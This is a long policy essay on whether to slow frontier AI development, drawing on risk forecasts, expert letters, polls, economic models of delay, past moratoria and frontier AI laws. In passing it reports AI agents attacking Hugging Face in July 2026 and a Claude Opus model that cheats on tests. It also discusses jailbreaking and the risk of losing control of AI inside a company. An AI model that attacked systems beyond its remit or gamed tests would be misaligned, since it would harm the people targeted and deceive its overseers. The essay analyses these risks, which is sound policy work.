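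Most of the participants expected AI to match the virologists after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025. Taken literally, the forecast would put the risk at 1.5% a year for 2028. However, participants who pictured this happening in the 2030s may have had in mind a model that was also more useful in general. The laboratory trial that summer suggests the test score was a weaker sign of danger than the forecasters assumed.

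The last row, which matters more for policy, gives the experts' estimate that two measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds. Developers of frontier models would keep the weights closed and prevent jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards), and major economies would make suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. Neither measure slows the growth of AI capability. If the experts are right, these limits on release and on DNA sales would achieve most of the reduction in this risk that a pause could. Neither measure is in place now, since anyone can download a model with strong virology scores and many DNA suppliers screen poorly.

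### Forecasts for cyberattack and loss of control

The nearest equivalent for the other two dangers is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 272 experts by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026). It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. In late 2025 the experts estimated the chance that each of 24 kinds of risk would cause a catastrophe within five years, once assuming that no one added new safeguards and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts by companies and governments.

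| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities, through misuse or accident | 21.5% | 12% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |

These numbers are alarming, but "catastrophe" here covers any event that causes over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. A cyberattack ten times as costly as NotPetya would count even if nobody died. The first row combines cyberattacks with biological and other weapons, so it gives no separate figure for an attack on the internet.

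Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI-caused disaster that kills around 800 million people by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%. In the best-known tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 forecasters debated for four months (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). Unlike in the pandemic study, the subject experts were considerably more worried about AI than the superforecasters.

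The Delphi percentages are probably inflated, for two reasons. First, they are means, and in the AI Impacts survey the mean was about three times the median. Second, respondents had to spread 100% over five levels of severity, and they may have put a few per cent on the top level whatever the risk was. Even with pragmatic safeguards, none of the 24 risks came out below 5%, although the list includes fraud and loss of privacy. The ranking, which has weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities near the top, is therefore more trustworthy than the percentages.

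Individuals have made more dramatic statements about loss of control, often without numbers. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". One reader might take "meaningful" to mean 1% and another 20%. Carlsmith gave a number (5%, later more than 10%, by 2070), and Amodei gave a date for the botnet he described, but each is one person's judgement.

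### How earlier forecasts turned out

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with earlier predictions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

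Todd was more bullish than most but still predicted that AI would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, and it passed $100 billion in July. The least accurate forecast came from the successor to the AI Impacts survey, which questioned over 1,000 researchers in December 2024. Their median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

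Other reviews found AI forecasts more accurate. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for 2025 was close to the result on most of the benchmarks it checked, including FrontierMath. The exception was a test of hacking ability, where forecasts were 20 percentage points too low. *Through a Glass Darkly*, published in Asterisk, reviewed predictions that 352 researchers made in 2016 and judged them "just right". So people can forecast AI progress reasonably well for a while and then fail to predict a change in its speed.

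They are also far too confident. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked people for ranges they were 90% confident would contain the answer. On one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half could contain the answer.

Restrictions should depend on what models can do rather than on when experts expect them to do it. If a law written in early 2025 had been set to take effect in the year forecasters expected AI to match expert virologists, it would have come into force at least five years late.

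### Speed is easier to forecast than disaster

People who were right about the speed of AI progress are not necessarily right about its danger, and superforecasters, who expected slower progress, have not necessarily underestimated the risk of catastrophe. Most forecasters underestimated what the models could do, but Todd notes that most, himself included, correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. A catastrophe depends both on what models can do and on what happens in the world around them. An attacker has to want to cause one and defenders have to fail, and benchmark scores don't measure either condition.

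Company leaders predict the speed of AI progress well partly because they know what they are about to build. That is a good reason to take Amodei seriously when he says agents will soon be much better at hacking, but it gives him no special knowledge of how quickly hospitals install security fixes or how many people want to start a plague.

Forecasters also can't learn from their mistakes about catastrophes as they do from their mistakes about benchmarks, because a few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence of how likely one is. If one forecast put the chance of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year and another put it at 1.5%, about 190 years would have to pass without one before that record was ten times as likely under the lower forecast as under the higher. An epidemic would be five times as likely under the higher forecast, but by then it would be too late to act on that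 evidence.

Most of the forecasts that matter for restriction are conditional, such as how much the risk of an engineered pandemic would fall if governments required DNA screening. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that no one yet knows how well they do on conditional ones. The same doubt applies to human forecasters, because nobody can check a conditional forecast if governments never adopt the policy.

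### The employees' letter of July 2026

An open letter is more like testimony than a survey, because people choose whether to sign it and someone else writes the text. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that AI capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They argued that no company or country could easily slow down alone.

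The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the request as help with slowing AI if that ever becomes necessary. The number of signers rose from 1,171 in an early version to 1,324 within days, and included the chief scientist of OpenAI and several of Anthropic's founders, including Amodei.

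The 2023 letters had more famous outsiders among their signers, but these signers work on the systems and know things that are not public, including how good the unreleased models are, how much of the research AI already does, and what has gone wrong. Their warning about automated research therefore deserves real weight, and it is consistent with METR's later finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. They are no better placed than other well-read people to judge the risk of pandemics.

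*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a first-day count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed the letter, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. It is unclear how well the signers represent their colleagues, since the 96% who had not signed may have disagreed, been too busy or not wanted their names in public. Signing was fairly safe at Anthropic and OpenAI because both companies endorsed the letter.

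The signers didn't all mean the same thing. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for it. Nate Soares, who wants development to halt, complained that the letter was "softpedaling" a danger that could kill everyone. Because the letter's wording let so many people with different views sign it, the signatures are weak support for any particular restriction.

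Commercial interest also makes the companies' motives harder to judge. Slowing development across the industry would cost the leading companies money, but it could also protect their lead. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (2026) reports that China dismissed the idea as a "Cold War tactic". Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic did not sign another letter that July, which defended open models. Anthropic responded by warning that people could misuse models for cyberattacks and biological attacks, but denied ever calling for a ban on open weights. Open-weight models are both a safety problem and competition for Anthropic, so its position on them doesn't show which concern matters more to it.

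Actions that require sacrifice are more convincing than signatures, because a company that only wanted to sound responsible could release a statement and carry on as before. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training.

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of public figures called the company "not a safe AI company" in a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*). The signers object that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause on its own. The signers include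 the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

The conduct these people complain about is public, so readers can judge it for themselves and the signers didn't need inside knowledge, as the July signers did. They ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, and they didn't have to agree about the danger. An accelerationist might sign because he thinks the warnings are insincere.

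Even if the charge of hypocrisy is fair, Anthropic's warnings could still be true. A tobacco company that admitted smoking was dangerous would be right even if it kept selling cigarettes. The charge is more useful as evidence about voluntary promises. Anthropic had committed to pausing under certain conditions, then withdrew the commitment in the middle of a race, which is a good argument for rules that a company can't drop when they become inconvenient.

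### What the public wants

Americans are more united than the experts. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten also called it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to Ortutay and Sanders' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). A September poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In another September poll, about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), though that poll followed a week of warnings from the industry.

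These polls suggest that a government could restrict AI without losing voters, at least until the drawbacks appear. Respondents give up nothing by saying that AI is moving "too fast". Slightly fewer than half of the people in the AP-NORC poll thought it highly important to compete with China, and some of them might answer differently if asked whether they would accept losing that competition in exchange for a slower pace. The polls are not evidence about how dangerous AI is, since most respondents have no more information than they get from the news.

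Many of them also worry about jobs. People were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to keep AI under human control, and a Minnesota truck driver told the Associated Press that his main fear was losing his job to self-driving trucks. A law requiring DNA orders to be screened and models to be tested for hacking ability could succeed completely without easing that fear.

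## Economic models of the costs and benefits of slowing down

Pollsters who find support for slower AI rarely ask what people would give up for it. A few economists and philosophers have tried to compare the benefits people would lose by waiting with the harm they might avoid.

### When a year's delay pays

As an illustration, suppose a year's delay in AI progress costs each person the equivalent of half a year of life, through later cures and lower incomes. A catastrophe would cost each person the 40 years they have left. Delay then pays if

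*fall in the chance of catastrophe* × 40 years > 0.5 years,

so a year's delay has to cut the risk by more than 1.25 percentage points. The size of the fall matters here, and the level of risk doesn't. A 20% risk is no reason to wait if it will still be 20% next year, whereas a 3% risk is a good reason if a year of safety work would halve it.

Half a year is an assumption, but death rates give a sense of scale. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.76% of the world's population. If AI would have saved all of those people and given each another 40 years, a year's delay would lose about 0.3 years of life per person, averaged over the world's population. The loss would be much larger only if AI made lives far longer or far better.

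| Change to the illustration | Fall in risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| None | 1.25 points |
| Delay costs two years of life per person | 5 points |
| Future generations count as much as everyone now alive | 0.63 points |
| Future generations count for 100 times as much | 0.012 points |

The last two rows assume that delay does not harm future generations, because the benefits will have arrived by the time they are born. If delay brings no extra safety, it does only harm, however much weight future people are given. That could happen if developers elsewhere carry on, or if researchers learn little without newer models to study, which is Amodei's criticism of the 2023 proposal.

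### Growth against survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; final journal version 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks what chance of extinction people should accept in return for much faster growth. The answer depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which Jones measures with a number called γ. Someone who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3. When γ is above 1, even infinite wealth can improve a year of life by only a limited amount.

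In the first version of the model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Using it for longer is worthwhile as long as

*yearly risk* × *value of a year of life* < *yearly growth*,

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of a year's consumption. For an average American that multiple is now about 6, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption is around $40,000. People should therefore keep using the AI until they are rich enough for the multiple to reach 10. With γ at 1 this takes 40 years, makes them 55 times richer and carries a total extinction risk of 33%. With γ at 2 it takes 4.5 years, and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, people should stop at once in either case. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up".

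The second version has a single risk of extinction at the moment people adopt the AI. The table shows the largest risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Longer lives make such a difference because extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Jones assumes that AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5% and that people discount the future by 1% a year. The value of the life ahead of them is then roughly proportional to 1/(1% + death rate), which rises from 50 to 67. A 25% chance of losing that life cancels the gain (67 × 0.75 ≈ 50), so even people who care very little about getting richer would accept a risk of about that size.

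Giving more weight to the future can raise the acceptable risk further. In Jones's example, the acceptable risk exceeds 90% if AI halves death rates, because never adopting AI would deprive every later generation of longer lives. In the break-even illustration, counting future people instead strengthened the case for delay. The results differ because Jones compares adopting AI with never adopting it, whereas a delay of a year or two would deprive later generations of almost nothing.

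For the same reason, Jones's cutoffs are a poor argument against a temporary slowdown. He notes that it may be best to wait until people can't reduce the risk any further. Tom Houlden added pauses to the model in "The AI Dilemma", a 2024 extension of Jones's paper. An error in the code at first hid some of the best solutions, and a correction in August 2025 showed that pausing was worthwhile for some values of the inputs.

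### How much to spend on safety

Slowing down and funding safety work are both ways to make AI safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million value that American government agencies typically place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000. He compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk.

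Jones's main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction, realised in ten years. Spending can reduce this risk by at most half, and spending a whole year's output would reduce it by a quarter. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output, or about $13,400 per American, every year for the decade, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. The best amount averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

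Nobody knows how much safety such sums would buy, and there may not be enough researchers to use them well. Jones's estimate of the value of safety is more useful, because it also applies to a slowdown. Reducing the risk by half a percentage point is worth about $50,000 per American, or $5,000 a year for ten years. A slowdown that achieved this would be worthwhile if it cost less than about 6% of output a year, even if we place no value on future generations.

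### Waiting to learn about harms

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give a different reason for going slowly. In their model, businesses can switch to a technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, some businesses can't switch back. The longer society goes without a disaster, the more confident it can be that none is coming, so the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later.

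An example from one economic model assumes a 20% chance that a disaster will ever occur and that, if one does, it will take 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The example also assumes that half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to give it up. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

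In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly, but only if the damage from a disaster is large compared with what the technology produces. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when misused, so the possible losses grow along with the benefits. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, where a short delay hardly affects them.

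In the model, unregulated businesses adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage it causes. One remedy is to ban it only in the sectors where it could do the most harm, until the risk is low enough. That supports limits on particular uses of AI more than limits on training. The model doesn't cover events like the July attack on Hugging Face, which came from a system that no business had adopted.

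Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns at the same speed however little it uses the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, finds that learning about harms only by using AI generally favours faster adoption. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. Gans's argument suits harms like these, which people can notice and correct, but using AI is a bad way to learn about engineered pandemics, because the first one could kill millions of people.

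### The precautionary principle

Under the precautionary principle, people should hold back from an activity that might do irreparable harm until they know more about it. Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI* describes the signatories of the 2023 pause letter, including Acemoglu, as following this principle.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Holding back a new drug protects patients from unknown side effects, but some will die of the disease it would have cured. He thinks the principle seems clear only because people notice the new risk and overlook the old one. He accepts a narrower form of precaution against catastrophes, as long as it takes account of the losses the precaution would cause.

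His objection refutes the idea that pausing AI is automatically the safe choice. A pause could still be right, because the risks of pausing and of continuing may be very unequal, and comparing them requires estimates of both.

### Counting the deaths during a delay

Bostrom weighs the risks and benefits of building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He likens building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He counts only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average, and supposes that superintelligence would cure ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, raising their life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97% (1 − 40/1,400). If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years only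 to 60, the limit would be 33%.

People can also launch later, when safety research has reduced the risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for a range of assumptions, some of which are in this table.

| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk now | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 80% risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14 years |
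| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Each yearly fall is a share of the remaining risk, so a 10% fall takes a 20% risk to 18%. Long delays are best when the risk is high and falls at a moderate speed, because waiting achieves little if the risk falls very slowly, and a short delay is enough if it falls very fast.

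Some of these answers depend heavily on the assumptions. With a 50% risk and no safety progress, the best choice changes from launching at once to never launching if people discount future years of life by 3% a year.

Bostrom's formula also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. To get an average of 40 remaining years, he assumes that one person in 40 dies every year, which would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to less than a third of that, because deaths are concentrated among the old. If his formula uses the actual death rate, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year grows from 8 months to about 11 years. That is somewhat too long, since today's population would die at a higher rate as it aged, but the best delay would still be several years.

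In a more detailed version of the model, safety research speeds up once researchers have a finished system to study. The best plan is then often to build that system quickly and pause for a few months or years before full use, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But his model counts the danger from the system itself only when people launch it, so it leaves out any loss of control inside the company before then.

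In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's analysis ignores future generations. He also argues that most people would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work and says his results do not by themselves support any particular policy.

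*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) considers humanity's long-term survival. In this model, waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety progress raises the chance of survival by more than that year's risk of some other catastrophe lowers it. Ordinary deaths during the delay don't affect the result, but Binder still found that accepting a risk of a few per cent from deploying AGI could be rational.

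### Which inputs are measured

| Model | What drives the result | Inputs based on data | Inputs assumed or guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones on growth and survival | γ, the extinction risk and AI's effect on death rates | Value of life, past growth | The risk, 10% growth, halved death rate |
| Jones on spending | Size of the risk and what spending achieves | Value of life, output per person | The risk, the share that spending can remove |
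| Acemoglu and Lensman | Size of the damage, whether businesses can switch back, speed of learning | Past growth, interest rates | All three drivers, and AI's growth advantage, which comes from a forecast |
| Bostrom | Starting risk, speed of safety progress, length of life after a launch | Death rates of young adults | The starting risk, safety progress, a cure for ageing |

Economists have estimated γ from people's choices, but their estimates vary, and Jones tries several values. The value of life is also less certain than it seems, because economists infer it mostly from how people treat small risks, such as the extra pay they accept for dangerous jobs, and people may not value the survival of everyone they know at the same rate.

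Economic models of a slowdown depend most on how much a year's delay would improve safety, which nobody has measured. Gray Swan's tests show that Anthropic's newer Opus model cheats much less than the one before, so developers can make measurable progress on one kind of misbehaviour. But that progress came with a new model, so it doesn't show what the same researchers would have achieved during a pause.

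### Would a pause store up progress?

Bostrom lists several ways a pause could backfire, including a build-up of unused computing power and better algorithms. If a pause stops companies from training large models while chipmakers and researchers carry on, capability could jump suddenly when the pause ends. People would also have missed the chance to learn from the weaker models that would have come in between.

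Suppose better chips and methods double the effective computing power available for training every six months. It would double four times during a two-year pause, so developers could start again with 16 times as much. If investors bought fewer chips because there were no new models to sell, and doubling took a year instead, the increase would be only fourfold. A rule that let developers use the extra power gradually would avoid most of the jump. The objection is strongest against a pause that stops only training and ends all at once, and weaker against pacing. A limit that also covered chips and research would reduce the build-up during the pause, but governments would have to control far more.

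Sudden acceleration could also widen the leading company's advantage. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* warns of this in the case of recursive self-improvement. A pause that ended for everyone at the same time might not have this effect, because rivals would have stored up progress too.

The objection also assumes that progress would be fairly smooth without a pause. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before makes that less certain. Bostrom doesn't estimate how large the jump after a pause would be, and there has never been an industry-wide pause to measure it from. The possibility of a jump is a good reason to plan how a pause would end before starting one, but not a good reason to rule out a pause.

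### Would more advanced AI reduce pandemic risk?

A delay also does more harm if AI is the best protection against other disasters. Bostrom expects that a well-aligned superintelligence could counter new biological weapons. Jones cites work by the economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggesting that faster growth might get humanity through a dangerous period sooner.

*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues that AI will at first raise the risk of extinction even if models refuse to help attackers, because it speeds up all of biology, including the knowledge someone would need to make a pathogen that could kill everyone. If AI packed a century of research into a decade, governments would have far less time to respond to each new danger. The essay concludes that AI could remove the risk completely only by controlling all of biology,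 which would mean people had lost control to it.

That conclusion is too strong. DNA screening can stop people from acting on dangerous knowledge they already have, and a policy can be worthwhile without removing the whole risk. One reply to the essay suggests steering AI towards defence, for example by training models to monitor for early signs of an attack. Another notes that early access to models gives software companies a head start on repairs, but biological vulnerabilities can't be repaired as quickly.

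Slowing AI development reduces the risk of attacks if it delays the attacks more than the defences. Suppose AI will make attacks much easier in two years, good defences will be ready in seven, and the yearly risk in between is 1%. The total risk over those five years is about 5%. If a slowdown delays AI by two years and the defences stay on schedule, the dangerous period shrinks to three years and the total risk to about 3%. If the defences depend on the same AI progress, they also arrive two years late, and the dangerous period still lasts five years.

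Defences such as cleaner indoor air and screening of DNA orders mostly need money, factories and laws, so they could stay on schedule if AI slowed down. Designing a vaccine against an unknown pathogen may depend much more on better AI, although the vaccine would still need trials and factories. Bostrom thinks that if death rates change sharply around the time AI reaches human level, they are more likely to rise than fall, partly because weapons could spread faster than new medicines can get through trials. So more advanced AI will probably raise pandemic risk in the near term unless the defences are built first.

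## What earlier moratoria and existing AI limits have achieved

Slowing AI development gains time only if developers comply. Scientists and governments have tried to restrict dangerous research or software several times since the 1970s. Some of those limits held and others failed, mostly for reasons that had little to do with how dangerous the work was.

### Two pauses in biology

In July 1974 the American biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. One kind might give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other put genes from animal viruses into bacteria. Berg's group feared that altered bacteria might escape and infect people, though no accident had happened.

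Nobody had the power to check who was complying, though Berg later wrote that the moratorium held everywhere. It ended after seven months, in February 1975, when about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to let most of the work resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, but to keep postponing the most dangerous ones. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the agreement into rules for the scientists it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as the early fears came to look exaggerated.

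The moratorium covered only a few experiments for a few months, and hardly anyone stood to make money from them yet. The later rules faced more commercial pressure. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, which was racing to clone the gene for insulin, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet approved, and later destroyed the results.

AI companies' position is much closer to that team's than to that of Berg's colleagues in 1974. One condition still holds, because so few companies train frontier models that their leaders could meet in one room. Asilomar is a better precedent for loss of control than for terrorism. Its organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda, so the people they brought together all wanted to avoid the accident they were discussing.

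The second pause began in October 2014, when the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It followed accidents with anthrax and the discovery of forgotten smallpox vials in federal laboratories. The NIH could check its own grants, but the government could only ask privately funded scientists to join in, and it had no power over foreign laboratories that took no American money. The pause at first stopped 21 projects, and the NIH then made exceptions for ten of them. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review of proposals. The new system reviewed only a handful of projects, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause.

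Much of the argument over the funding pause was about which experiments it covered. In 2016 the NIH decided that it did not cover work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, on condition that the researchers report immediately if an altered virus grew much better than the original. In 2021 the NIH said that EcoHealth Alliance, which held the grant, had failed to report one such result promptly. EcoHealth disputed this. Capability thresholds for AI have the same weakness if developers decide whether their own results have crossed them. The government could enforce the pause by withholding research funding, but it can't do the same with frontier AI models, because private investors and customers pay for them.

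### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since March 1975, forbids states to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons. It allows peaceful work such as making vaccines, but has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, many of them for an organisation called Biopreparat that posed as a civilian drug business. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian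 president, admitted to it in 1992 and ordered it closed. American and British experts visited some civilian sites, but Russia never opened the military ones to them.

The Biological Weapons Convention did make biological weapons programmes illegal, and no government now openly claims a right to such weapons. But most governments gave up weapons they hardly wanted. The United States had already abandoned its programme in 1969, partly because it saw little military use for them. Frontier AI is close to the opposite case, since governments expect both wealth and military advantage from it.

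An AI treaty would be easier to check in one respect, because a frontier training run needs an enormous number of chips and as much electricity as a town, which makes it harder to hide than a laboratory. But seeing the building doesn't reveal what the chips are doing, just as satellite pictures of a Soviet factory could not show whether it made vaccines or weapons. Governments that want an AI treaty should agree on inspections before they sign. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating inspections after the treaty took effect, and in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, partly because it feared for its companies' trade secrets, an objection AI companies would share.

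### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s American law classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies could generally export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. Netscape therefore made a version of its web browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and a much weaker version for everybody else.

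The fixed limit became outdated. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit key in eight days using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, broke one in three and a half hours.

US export controls on encryption could stop physical shipments, but they couldn't stop people abroad from downloading software. Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program, PGP, spread abroad soon after he released it in 1991. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. The program's publishers later printed its source code as books, which could legally be exported, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages. By 1999 a team at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. American software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign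 rivals, and an appeals court ruled that controls on source code violated free speech. In January 2000 the government dropped most of the limits.

The controls gave the intelligence agencies several more years in which most foreign traffic was easy to read. They also left a lasting flaw, because many websites went on supporting the old weak keys. In 2015, researchers scanned secure sites and found that attackers could exploit these keys on roughly a third of them.

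An open-weight model spreads as a file, just as PGP did, but training a new frontier model requires physical chips that few companies make. The encryption case is therefore a strong warning about limits on distributing models but only a weak one about limits on training them. It is also a warning about fixed numerical thresholds, which AI laws use too.

### Laws on frontier models

Four laws now set duties for developers of the most capable models.

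| Law | Whom it binds | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed if training took more than 10²⁵ operations | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, secure the model against theft | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
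| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, and a yearly independent audit from 2028 | January 2027 |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the duties in New York. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois was the first state to require independent audits.

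An operation here is one step of arithmetic. A chip that does 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 800 years to reach 10²⁵, so 10,000 such chips would take about a month. A fixed threshold like this will become outdated, as the 40-bit limit did, but the European Commission can change it and can also designate a model that falls below it.

The maximum fines are much higher in the EU than in California or New York. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with yearly revenue of $50 billion, the EU maximum is $1.5 billion, while a $1 million fine equals about ten minutes of revenue.

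None of these laws limits how powerful a model a developer may train. Developers must assess the risks, publish the required information and report what goes wrong. The European Commission comes closest to having the power to set such a limit, because it can order a company to restrict a model's availability on the EU market or withdraw it. The company could still train the model and use it elsewhere.

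The American laws also let each company write many of its own rules. California requires a large developer to follow the framework it has published, but the developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. This makes it harder for a developer to break a promise quietly, but it can still drop one openly. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that California's law also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, including risks from a developer's internal use of its models. Such a report might have drawn attention to OpenAI's prototype before July, but it would not have stopped the test.

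### Anthropic's promise to pause

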